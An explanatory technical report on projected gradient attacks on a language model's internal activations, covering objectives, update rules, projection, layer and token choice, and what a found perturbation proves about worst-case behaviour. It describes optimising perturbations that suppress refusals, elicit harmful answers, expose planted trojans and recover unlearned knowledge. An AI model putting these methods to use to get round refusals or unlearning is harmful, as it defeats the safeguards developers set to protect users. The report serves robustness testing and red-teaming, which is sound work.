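# Projected gradient attacks on a model's internal states

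## Perturbing a model's internal states: the basic ideas

A projected gradient attack on a model's internal states tests a trained neural network. The tester runs an ordinary input through the network without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). Partway through, the tester adds a small vector to the numbers the network has produced so far, then lets the rest of the network finish. A gradient-based search chooses the vector to make the output as bad as possible, which might mean a wrong label, a harmful answer, or text that the developers had tried to remove. After each step, a projection keeps the vector within a fixed size limit.

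The method belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Researchers first used it on images, where the vector changes pixels. They later applied it to the network's internal states, partly because text does not allow small changes.

### A network cut in two

A network can be split at any layer into two functions. The first, f, turns the input x into activations, the vector of numbers at that layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into output. The whole network is then g(f(x)), and an attack on its activations computes g(f(x) + δ), where δ is the added vector, called the perturbation. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation, while *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) uses f_before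 and f_after for the same two halves. The tester decides where to split the network, and a later split moves layers from g into f without changing the model.

In a language model, x is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The first layer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each attention block and each feed-forward block in a transformer computes an update and adds it to the vector at a token's position. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

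That running vector is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each token has its own vector, so f(x) for a prompt of n tokens is a table with n rows, and δ may change every row or only some.

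Attackers target the residual stream because everything passes through it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (November 2026) describes it as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Feed-forward blocks work on each position separately, while attention heads read the current position and all earlier ones. So a vector added at layer 10 to the third token of a prompt reaches later layers at that position directly and reaches later tokens through attention, but it doesn't affect earlier tokens. The vector also doesn't fade by itself, because information stays in the stream unless a layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

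Researchers use different terms for a model's internal state vectors. Ferrando and colleagues use "activations" and "representations" interchangeably, and others write "latents" or "hidden states".

### Loss, gradient and norm

An attacker searching for bad behaviour needs a number that measures it, and can use the loss from training. For classifiers and language models, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right output. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An untargeted attack raises the loss on good behaviour, regardless of what the model outputs instead. A targeted attack raises the log-probability of one chosen bad output. With a language model, that output is usually a string of tokens. The string's probability is the product of each token's probability given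 the tokens before it, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token. The quantity that the attacker maximises is called the objective, J.

The gradient of J with respect to δ shows how J would change if each entry of δ increased slightly. Backpropagation computes this gradient in one backward pass. Training uses the same procedure to compute gradients with respect to the weights, which the attack holds fixed.

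A norm measures the size of a vector. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The max norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. The radius ε is the largest norm that δ may have.

Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, (3, 4), and J rises by 2 for each unit added to the first and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The gradient is then (2, −1). If δ can have a Euclidean length of at most 1, the best choice points along the gradient, roughly (0.89, −0.45), and raises J by about 2.24. If δ can instead have a max norm of at most 1, the best choice is (1, −1), which raises J by 3. The same numerical limit allows longer perturbations under the max norm, and the gap widens with dimension. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a vector with max norm 1 can have a Euclidean length of 64.

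Real networks are nonlinear, so a gradient is reliable only near the point where backpropagation computed it. Projected gradient attacks therefore take many small steps.

The radius also lacks a natural unit inside a network. A pixel has a known range, and a change of one brightness level means the same thing in every picture, but activations can take almost any scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that when they trained networks with unbounded hidden units against perturbations of hidden layers, the activations grew very large, which made the perturbations small by comparison. In the toy case above, δ was a fifth as long as the activation (3, 4). It would be only one five-hundredth as long as an activation of (300, 400). A decade later, Casper and colleagues still found it hard to interpret the perturbation size or choose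 it in a principled way.

### From pixels to activations

This line of research began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the shortest vector that, when added to an image, would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to find approximate solutions. They found such vectors, often too faint to see, for every sample they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

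They also compared the vectors with random noise on a small network that classified handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while stronger random noise, at 0.1, caused no errors. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) explain in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that in a space of many dimensions, an average noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss. A network that withstands random noise may therefore still fail badly in directions that only a search will find.

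Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the weakness comes from how linear these networks are. If every input to a unit shifts by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the unit's weighted sum rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. The change in the sum therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Their attack applies this idea by computing the gradient once and moving every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. With ε at 0.25, this one step made a simple digit classifier wrong on 99.9% of test images.

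An attack that takes one large step relies on the gradient at the starting point, even far from that point. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) replaced the large step with many small ones, clipping the pixels after each so that the image stayed within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues generalized this into projected gradient descent in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They define a set of allowed perturbations, then take repeated gradient steps, projecting back into the set after each one. They also express attack and defence in a single formula as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss while the weights stay fixed, which is what an attack on a frozen model does. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to minimize that loss.

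The loss surface of the inner problem has many separate peaks, so it was not obvious that gradient steps could solve it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. Much of the trust in PGD as a worst-case test comes from these experiments, which perturbed the pixels of small images. Whether peaks in a language model's residual stream behave the same way has to be tested separately.

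Researchers have perturbed hidden layers since the first work on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial changes to the outputs of each layer during training, and changes at higher layers initially seemed to them to help more than changes at the input. This remained a minor line of work for images, because pixels are continuous and anyone can alter them.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts because tokens are discrete, and no word lies a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Miyato and colleagues noted that the usual coding of a word, a long list of zeros with a single one, doesn't admit infinitesimal changes, so they perturbed the word embeddings, which are vectors of real numbers. Modern language models have the same obstacle at the tokenizer, which Casper and colleagues note is not differentiable. The embeddings are the first place where a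 gradient step makes sense, but it can also be applied at any later layer.

Gradients can still help with attacks on text. Fort mentions methods that combine them with greedy search to choose which tokens to swap in, but these methods have to jump from one token to another. They also have far fewer options for each token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 amounts to about 16 bits, while the activation vector for that token, in a small model with 512 dimensions stored at 16 bits each, has 8,192 bits, though the model may not use all that precision.

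### Input, activations or weights

Suppose a chat model refuses to write a guide to breaking into a computer network. Someone who still wants the guide could try to get it in several ways.

The person could change the prompt by rewording the request or adding a string of odd characters that happens to work. This is an input-space attack. It changes neither f nor g, and anyone with access to the chat window can try it.

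In a latent attack, the software running the model adds a perturbation δ to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt. This changes the output but leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged, so if the model originally refused the prompt, it refuses again once δ is removed.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on examples in which it complies. Both f and g become different functions, so the tester is, strictly speaking, examining a different model. No vector is needed at run time, and the new behaviour can appear on any later prompt.

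Embedding attacks belong with attacks on internal states, although they act so early that they look like changes to the input. The vectors they produce generally match no token, so nobody could type them. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from text attacks because they alter the continuous embeddings directly, which requires full access to the model. The paper reports that embedding attacks trigger harmful behaviour more efficiently than text attacks or fine-tuning.

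A latent attack also differs from activation steering, in which researchers add a vector they found by studying the model, such as a direction that seems to represent a concept. The arithmetic at run time can be identical, but an attacker optimises δ directly for the bad outcome, so δ need not correspond to any concept.

### Who can reach the activations, and who only wants to look

Miyato and colleagues said in 2016 that their method was not meant as a defence, since an adversary presumably could not access the embedding layer. Adversaries usually still lack that access when a model is behind a commercial interface. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues observe that such interfaces mostly accept only text, and that a perturbation found on one model does not transfer directly to another because their embedding spaces differ.

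With an open-weight model, however, anyone who downloads the weights can read and alter every activation. Schwinn and colleagues list harms that need no access to a closed model, including instructions for malicious software, misinformation, and fake accounts that reply to real users. The efficiency result in *Soft Prompt Threats* is a partial answer to the objection that latent attacks add little to the danger because anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away. Latent attacks also have a use unrelated to refusals. Developers sometimes train a model to forget particular information, and in the same paper Schwinn and colleagues used embedding attacks to extract some of it.

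Fort describes two further routes. Some retrieval systems encode documents as vectors and place them next to the prompt's activations, skipping the token stage. Anyone who controls the retrieval pipeline can then write activations directly, which is close to full access. Some models that accept pictures also insert encoded images among the text vectors. A user who can only upload a picture has less access, because they control only the pixels and can produce only vectors that the image encoder outputs for some picture.

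A tester inside a company may have no such attacker in mind. Casper and colleagues worry about failures that developers do not find before release, namely jailbreaks nobody has thought of, rare events, and trojans, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. They state that the threat they consider is "*not* an attacker that has access to the latent space". In one experiment, they planted trojans in a language model, each of which made the model answer a keyword with a nonsense string. A tester who does not know the keyword could try prompts for a very long time without finding it. If the activations it produces lie close to ordinary ones, however, a gradient search could bring out the behaviour without the keyword. The team hypothesises that networks represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form in their inner layers, which would make some failures easier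 to reach from there than from the input.

Someone who holds the weights has a working attack once a perturbation makes the model produce the guide, however strange the vector is. A tester needs more evidence. Casper and colleagues note that real inputs cannot produce every latent state, so the tester still has to check whether any prompt could bring the model near the state that the search found. The tester also has to check whether the failure came from the model or from the content of δ itself.

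## The algorithm, step by step

The attack solves a maximisation problem with one constraint. For a prompt x and a network split into f and g, the tester looks for the perturbation that solves

maximise J(g(f(x) + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attack can change only δ. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) derive the image version of this problem from ordinary training by swapping the roles of weights and data. In a latent attack, the activations take the place of the data.

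### Choosing the objective

For a good output y (the right label, or a refusal), the untargeted objective is

J = −log P(y | f(x) + δ).

For a chosen bad output ỹ, the targeted objective is

J = log P(ỹ | f(x) + δ).

When ỹ has t tokens, Fort divides this log-probability by t. The division doesn't move the maximum, but it shrinks the gradient by a factor of t, which matters if the step length depends on the gradient's size.

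Some attacks combine the two. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, pair each harmful request with a harmful answer r and a refusal c. With the sign turned so that higher is worse behaviour, their objective is

J = log P(r | f(x) + δ) + log(1 − P(c | f(x) + δ)).

The attack's objective has one term that raises the probability of the harmful answer and a second that lowers the probability of the refusal. To recover a topic that developers trained a model to forget, Sheshadri and colleagues drop the second term and raise the probability of each next token in ordinary text about the topic.

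The form of J also decides how strong the gradient is at the start of the search. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, work this out for cross-entropy. Write z for the scores that enter the softmax, called logits, and p for the probabilities that come out. The gradient of −log p_y is then

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summing over the wrong outputs i.

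If the model is almost certain of the right output, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole expression is nearly zero. Computers store numbers to limited precision and may round it to exactly zero, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein show this on a defended image classifier. PGD had almost no effect on it until they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label.

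The targeted objective doesn't have this vanishing-gradient problem at the start, because the gradient of log p for an unlikely output is roughly that output's logit gradient minus the logit gradient of the currently most likely output. The term log(1 − P(c)) also keeps a usable gradient. For a single token, its gradient points in the same direction as that of −log P(c), but is scaled by P(c) instead of 1 − P(c). At P(c) = 0.9999, this makes it about ten thousand times larger.

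An attack can also avoid the problem by leaving out the softmax. The margin is the logit of the right output minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, and the model errs when it is negative. The attack can set J to minus the margin. Croce and Hein also divide by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that rescaling the logits doesn't change J.

### Ascent or descent

In this report, J is always a quantity to maximise, so the attack adds its gradient steps to δ. The sign convention varies between papers. Mądry and colleagues describe their method as descent on the negative loss, although their printed formula adds the gradient. Fort and Sheshadri's team minimise a loss on the bad output, so they subtract the gradient. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) maximise a function L at the bad output in their targeted attack. They call L a loss, but they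 describe the attack as raising the likelihood of that output, which matches the formula only if L is a log-likelihood.

A sign error is dangerous because it makes the model look robust. The attack lowers J instead of raising it, which pushes the model towards better behaviour, and the tester records a pass. Plotting J against the step number reveals the error immediately.

### One run from start to finish

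```
given: frozen f and g, prompt x, objective J,
       radius ε, step size α, step count T

h ← f(x)                          # forward pass to the chosen layer
δ ← a starting point with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
best_value ← −infinity

for t = 0, 1, ..., T:
    value ← J(g(h + δ))           # add δ, finish the forward pass
    if value > best_value:
        best ← δ;  best_value ← value
    if t = T: leave the loop
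    d ← gradient of value with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + step(d, α)            # move uphill
    δ ← project(δ, ε)             # return to the allowed set

generate text from x, with best added to the activations
```

Because δ enters after f, backpropagation can stop when it reaches δ. The first half of the network runs once, and each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the second half. Splitting the network at a later layer therefore reduces the computation per step.

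For a targeted attack on a language model, Fort computes activations for the prompt followed by the target text, adds the perturbation to the first few positions, and compares the model's next-token scores with the target tokens. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so one forward pass gives the scores for all t target tokens, and the target text doesn't change the prompt's activations.

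During this search, the model always receives the correct earlier target tokens, even where it would have generated different ones. A separate test has the model continue from its own tokens. Fort counts an attack as successful only if the model generates the target when it picks the most likely token at every step. It will do so if each target token is the most likely one given those before it, because each correct token then gives the model the right context for the next.

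A high J doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the target when the software samples tokens at random. Suppose a 50-token target has a log-probability of −5, spread evenly across its tokens. Each token then has a probability of about 0.90, so always choosing the most likely token produces the whole target, but random sampling produces it with probability e⁻⁵, which is less than 1%.

The perturbation has to stay in effect while the model generates text. Transformer software usually processes the prompt once and stores what later tokens attend to, so a δ added during that pass influences everything the model generates.

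### Update rules

The update rule turns the gradient d into a step. The table lists four common rules. D is the number of entries in δ, and the last column gives the Euclidean length of the step.

| Rule | Added to δ | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | α·d | α‖d‖ |
| Normalised gradient | α·d/‖d‖ | α |
| Sign | α·sign(d) | α√D |
| Adam | α·m/√v | about α√D at first |

Raw gradient steps are long where J is steep and tiny where it is flat, so an α that suits one prompt or layer may be useless for another. The other rules remove most of this dependence, though none helps if the gradient is exactly zero.

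If J is locally linear, the normalised step increases it most for a given Euclidean length, and the sign step increases it most for a given max norm, as with the toy gradient (2, −1) earlier. Testers usually choose the step rule that matches the norm limiting δ. A value of α chosen for one rule doesn't carry over to the other, because at the same α the sign step's Euclidean length is √D times as large.

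Adam, the standard optimiser for training networks, keeps running averages of each entry's past gradients (m) and their squares (v), and scales the entry's step by m/√v (with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). On the first step, this ratio is the sign of the gradient. Later, entries whose gradient keeps changing sign move less. Fort runs Adam without projection for up to 300 steps with a step size of 0.1, stopping early if the model produces the target. At up to roughly 0.1 per step, an entry could travel about 30 units. A successful search therefore shows that some perturbation works, but not that it is small.

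### Projection

If a step takes δ outside the allowed set, projection moves it to the nearest point in the set. The projection has a simple formula for both common norms.

For the Euclidean norm: δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖).

For the max norm: δ_i ← max(−ε, min(ε, δ_i)), for each entry i.

The Euclidean formula leaves δ unchanged if its length is at most ε and otherwise scales it down to length ε, keeping its direction. The max-norm formula clips each entry separately to the range [−ε, ε], which can change the direction. For example, with ε = 0.5 it changes (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1).

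Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo explain why projection never undoes a step's progress toward the best allowed point. The Euclidean ball and the max-norm box are both convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the set. When δ lands outside the set, the nearest allowed point is therefore unique, and moving δ there brings it closer to every allowed point, including the unknown best one.

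Some testers want every perturbation to have exactly the same size, so that they can compare results between models or layers. They use the sphere, the surface of the ball, with the formula

δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖.

Projecting onto the sphere also stretches short perturbations. The sphere is not convex, so the guarantee that relies on convexity fails. At δ = 0, every point on the sphere is equally near, and the projection formula divides by zero. The sphere also excludes any smaller perturbation that would have done more damage. If J is linear, excluding smaller perturbations doesn't lower the maximum, because the maximum over the ball lies on its surface anyway.

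### Starting points, restarts and the δ to keep

The simplest start is δ = 0. The first gradient is then computed at the model's ordinary state, and every run gives the same result apart from rounding. The other usual choice is a random point in the allowed set. To draw one from a Euclidean ball, the tester takes a vector of normally distributed random numbers, divides it by its length and multiplies it by a random radius. The teaching notebook *Adversarial Examples for ML* replaces any length below one billionth with one billionth to prevent division by zero.

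In high dimensions, nearly every random start sits almost on the surface of the ball. For a vector with 4,096 entries, the chance that a uniformly drawn point lies within 99% of the radius is 0.99 to the power 4,096, which is effectively zero. The random start also points nearly at right angles to the gradient, so it uses up the size limit without doing any damage yet.

With restarts, the attack runs from several random starting points and keeps the result with the highest J. Ten restarts take ten times as much compute as a single run. Restarts help when J has several peaks of different heights, because a gradient search tends to climb whichever peak is nearby.

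The last δ in a run isn't always the best. Suppose δ is a single number, J = −|δ − 0.1|, which peaks at 0.1, and each normalised step has size α = 0.25. Starting from 0, the search jumps to 0.25, then back to 0, and keeps alternating. J alternates between −0.1 and −0.15, so the final result depends on whether T is odd or even. Keeping the best δ removes that dependence, but the search still gets no closer to the peak until α shrinks.

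Croce and Hein automate the shrinking of the step size. Their version of PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole ball, and reviews progress at set points. For a run of 100 steps, their formula schedules reviews at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size halves at a review if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous review raised J. It also halves if the best value hasn't improved since the previous review and the step size didn't change at that review. After each halving, the search returns to the best point so far. In the example above, a step of 0.125 from 0 would land at 0.125 and raise J to −0.025. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the long early steps. The user sets only the number of steps.

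### A worked example

Suppose the chosen layer holds two numbers, h = (1, 1), and the rest of the network computes the margin 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 5. The model is right as long as the margin is positive, and it starts at 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. The attack sets J to minus the margin, so the gradient of J is (−3, −4) everywhere. Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the normalised direction is (−0.6, −0.8).

With α = 0.25, each step adds (−0.15, −0.2). Let ε = 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, and start from zero.

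After one step, δ = (−0.15, −0.2) and the margin is 2 − 0.45 − 0.8 = 0.75. The second step gives δ = (−0.3, −0.4), whose length is 0.5. The margin is now 2 − 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.5, so the model is wrong. A third step reaches (−0.45, −0.6), whose length is 0.75. Projection multiplies this by 0.5/0.75 and returns it to (−0.3, −0.4).

No allowed perturbation lowers the margin further. The margin can fall by at most the radius times the length of the gradient, which is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and this takes it from 2 to −0.5.

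The attack can instead start from δ = (0.4, −0.3), which also has length 0.5 and so lies on the boundary. This δ is at right angles to the gradient, so 3 × 0.4 and 4 × (−0.3) cancel and the margin is still 2. The first step leads to (0.25, −0.5), which has length 0.559. Projection multiplies it by 0.5/0.559 = 0.894, giving (0.224, −0.447) and a margin of 2 + 0.67 − 1.79 = 0.88. Further steps move δ along the circle.

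| Steps taken | δ from zero | Margin | δ from the boundary | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2.00 | (0.40, −0.30) | 2.00 |
| 1 | (−0.15, −0.20) | 0.75 | (0.22, −0.45) | 0.88 |
| 2 | (−0.30, −0.40) | −0.50 | (0.06, −0.50) | 0.18 |
| 3 | (−0.30, −0.40) | −0.50 | (−0.07, −0.50) | −0.18 |
| 4 | (−0.30, −0.40) | −0.50 | (−0.15, −0.48) | −0.36 |
| 5 | (−0.30, −0.40) | −0.50 | (−0.20, −0.46) | −0.44 |
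| 6 | (−0.30, −0.40) | −0.50 | (−0.24, −0.44) | −0.47 |

A tester who started the search at the boundary and stopped after two steps would report that the model survives by a margin of 0.18. But the same model fails at the same radius after two steps from zero, so the first result shows only how far that search had got.

A search that starts at zero and takes normalised steps can reach the boundary only if T × α is at least ε. Twenty steps of 0.01 would cover a distance of only 0.2 and leave the margin at 1. A search that starts on the far side of the ball has to cover a distance of 2ε. For example, moving from (0.3, 0.4) to (−0.3, −0.4) takes four steps of 0.25.

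The approach from the boundary is slow because each step pushes δ straight along the damaging direction, so the sideways part shrinks only when projection scales down the whole vector. Near the end, projection multiplies δ by about 0.5/0.75, so the remaining sideways part falls by only a third per step. In thousands of dimensions, a random start is much more like (0.4, −0.3) than like zero, so with few steps it can give a weaker test than starting from zero.

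This example also shows how the search can fail when the starting point, step rule and constraint don't suit each other. On the sphere, a search that starts at (0.3, 0.4) never moves, because the step leads to (0.15, 0.2) and the projection scales it back to (0.3, 0.4). Sign steps inside the Euclidean ball fail less obviously. Starting from zero, they always change both entries by the same amount, so however long the search runs, it gets no further than about (−0.354, −0.354), where the margin of −0.475 is just short of the true worst case.

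The gradient in this example is the same everywhere, so a bad starting point only slows the attack down. In a real network, a bad starting point can also lead the attack to a lower local maximum, where extra steps won't help.

### Which layers and which tokens

A latent attack involves several further decisions, most of which have no counterpart for pixels. (The section on controlled comparisons takes up which ones work best.)

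The tester can perturb one layer or several. Fort adds δ right after the embedding layer in the main experiments. Casper and colleagues perturb layer 4 of 32 in their text-generation experiments. Sheshadri's team perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of a 32-layer model. They optimise the four perturbations together but give each its own limit, so they project each one separately.

Perturbing four layers, each within a radius of ε, allows a much larger total shift than perturbing one layer within the same radius. The residual stream carries a vector added at layer 8 forward to layer 16, where the attack adds another. If the layers in between passed everything along unchanged, the total shift by layer 30 could reach 4ε, but in practice they may amplify it. The activations at layer 16 also depend on the perturbation at layer 8, so the software has to recompute everything from the first perturbed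 layer onward at each step.

The attack also requires choosing which token positions to perturb. Sheshadri's team perturbs only the prompt tokens, because their method trains the attacker and the model on different answers to the same prompt. Restricting δ to the prompt also keeps the test closer to actual use. The answer doesn't exist yet when the model starts to write, so there is no obvious place to apply a perturbation fitted to the tokens of a particular answer. Such a perturbation could also spell out that answer one position at a time.

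The perturbation can be limited to a single token position. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the residual stream at one position and continues the forward pass with all other activations fixed. That experiment samples its perturbations instead of optimising them, but a gradient attack can use the same restriction by setting δ to zero everywhere else.

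A universal perturbation has to fit prompts of different lengths. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) solves this by attacking the fixed sentence that introduces every question in a biology test, so the same δ applies to the same tokens each time. The attack perturbs those tokens at layer 5, under a Euclidean limit. J becomes an average over many questions, and each step follows the average gradient. Che and colleagues chose universal attacks to guard against answer forcing, since one short perturbation can't easily encode a separate answer for every question. Their latent attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. One of their text attacks, which uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap, needed at least 5,120 forward passes but at most 50 backward passes.

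### What the radius measures

For a prompt of n tokens, δ has n rows, and "‖δ‖ ≤ ε" can limit either the length of each row or the total length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared row lengths. With 100 tokens, the per-token limit allows a total length of up to 10ε. The whole-sequence limit allows only ε, which the attack can put entirely on one token or spread evenly at ε/10 per token.

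A per-token limit allows a larger total perturbation on longer prompts, while a whole-sequence limit lets the attack concentrate on the most sensitive token. Published formulas often leave the choice unclear. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues write ‖δ_i‖₂ ≤ ε, where i numbers the prompts, but the formula alone doesn't show whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt. Comparing two radii therefore requires first checking which limit each one uses.

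The radius should also be judged relative to the length, or norm, of the activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives a typical activation length of about 56 for the residual stream at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 768 dimensions per token. A per-token radius of 5.6 would be a tenth of that length. When comparing layers, Casper and colleagues set ε to a fixed proportion of the activation norm in each batch. Sheshadri's team tried a range of values and chose among them based on the results.

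### Keeping δ near ordinary activations

A ball treats all directions alike, but activations don't spread out equally in all directions. Several methods reshape the allowed set for this reason.

Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the minimum and maximum of the unperturbed ones across all neurons in the batch, to reduce the risk of ending up in an irrelevant part of the latent space. Clipping can't break the size limit, because the original activation already lies inside the range, so clipping an entry of f(x) + δ can only move it closer to its original value. The safeguard is loose because the most extreme neuron sets the range for all of them, and because a state can have every entry within range and still be a combination that no prompt produces.

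A variant of the attack uses normalised coordinates. It optimises δ under the usual limit, then multiplies each entry by σ_i, the standard deviation of that neuron's activations in the batch, before adding δ to the activations. A floor on the scaled values keeps some minimal perturbation available. Without the floor, the allowed set is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where activations vary more.

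Rescaling the activations by their standard deviations can change which attack is best. Suppose the standard deviations in the worked example are 2 and 0.5. In the new coordinates, the gradient of J is (−6, −2), with length 6.32. The worst-case margin for ε = 0.5 is 2 − 3.16 = −1.16, reached by adding about (−0.95, −0.08) to the original activations. Almost all of this perturbation now falls on the first number, although the second has the larger weight in the margin. The perturbation has length 0.5 in the new coordinates but 0.95 in the original ones.

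Scaling each neuron separately ignores how neurons vary together. Sheshadri and colleagues test a method that accounts for this on the task of making a model forget the Harry Potter books. They run principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on activations from Harry Potter text and from rewritten versions without the recognisable details. They optimise and limit the perturbation in whitened coordinates, where the activations vary equally along each of these directions, then convert it back and add it to the model's states. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, full whitening corresponds to the limit δᵀC⁻¹δ ≤ ε². They wanted to favour changes that keep a passage coherent but stop the model from recognising its source.

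A stricter option confines δ to a few directions. The curvature experiment of 2026 draws its vectors from the top principal components of the activations at a layer, or from those of the differences between successive token states in a single text. An attack can do the same by setting δ = Uz, where the columns of U are m perpendicular unit vectors, and searching over the m entries of z. Since δ and z have the same length, the projection formula still applies to z. Fort uses a cruder restriction in some experiments, allowing the attack to alter only a random fraction of the dimensions.

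Projections onto all these sets are easy to compute, at least in suitable coordinates. If the limit is on the model's behaviour rather than the size of δ, there may be no formula for the nearest allowed point. Fu and Barez limit how much the perturbation may change the model's loss, and replace projection with a Lagrangian penalty that grows when the change exceeds the limit.

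## Theory: what a found perturbation proves about the worst case

A search gives the tester a perturbation δ and the value of J it produces, which the tester can confirm by running the model once more with δ added. But the tester usually wants to know how badly the model could behave on the inputs it will actually receive. How much the tester can learn about that from the search depends on how close the search came to the true maximum and on which internal states real inputs can produce.

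### Lower and upper bounds

J_found is the value of J that the search returns, J_ball is the highest value of J in the allowed set, and J_input is the highest value of J that any input of concern produces.

J_found is a lower bound on J_ball, the true maximum, because the search only visits points in the set. A high J_found therefore proves that the set contains a failure, but a low one doesn't rule out a failure, because J_ball may be much higher. In the earlier worked example, a search that stopped after two steps missed a failure in the ball.

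J_input can't exceed J_ball either, provided that the set contains every state those inputs can reach. Under that condition,

J_found ≤ J_ball and J_input ≤ J_ball.

Both inequalities have J_ball on the larger side, so they don't settle whether J_found is above or below J_input. Logic alone allows a latent attack to exaggerate the danger from inputs or to understate it.

Proving that a model is safe requires a proven upper bound U on J_ball, and gradient search can't supply one. If the set also contains every state of concern, then J_input ≤ J_ball ≤ U, so a U below the failure threshold rules out failure on all the inputs that produce those states.

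In the same toy network, the margin is 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 5, the ordinary state is (1, 1), and the attack at radius 0.5 ends at (0.7, 0.6) with a margin of −0.5. Suppose only four inputs exist, and they produce the states (1, 1), (1.3, 0.8), (0.8, 1.2) and (0.2, 0.9), with margins of 2, 2.1, 2.2 and −0.8. The attack has found a failure that no input causes and missed the one that an input does cause. It missed (0.2, 0.9) because that state is about 0.81 away from the ordinary state. A radius of 0.81 would include it, but the worst margin in the ball would then be about −2.05, much lower than the −0.8 that the worst input produces.

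### States that inputs can reach

A perturbed state f(x) + δ is reachable if some real input x′ has the same activations at every token position. The second half of the network receives the same activations in both cases, so x′ produces the same output as the attack. The table covers the case where the allowed set contains a failing state.

| | An input can produce the failing state | No input can produce it |
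|---|---|---|
| The search finds it | The model fails on a real input, though the tester still has to find that input | The model fails for anyone who can write to its activations, and perhaps for nobody else |
| The search misses it | The tester passes a model that a prompt can break | The tester is wrong about the set, but the miss matters only where someone can write to the activations |

If a search finds no failing state in the set, the tester can't tell from the search whether none exists or the search missed one. Even if the set contains none, inputs whose states lie outside it may still cause failures.

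Most perturbed states probably cannot be reached by any prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, but these produce only a finite set of points in a continuous space. For a transformer trained from random initial weights, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a state changed by activation steering has probability zero of exactly matching a state that any prompt produces. Even if the steering vector is chosen to force a match at one token position, the match breaks at the next position with probability one.

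These theorems cover a single vector added at every position. A PGD attack can usually choose a different row of δ for each token, so some perturbations can produce reachable states. For any prompt x′ of the same length, δ = f(x′) − f(x) produces one, if the radius allows it. But an ordinary objective doesn't steer the search towards those isolated points.

A tester also doesn't need an exact match. If a prompt's state lies within distance r of the perturbed one, and J changes by at most L per unit of distance between them, then J on that prompt is within L × r of the attack's value. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, and their theorems don't cover the rounding of activations to low precision.

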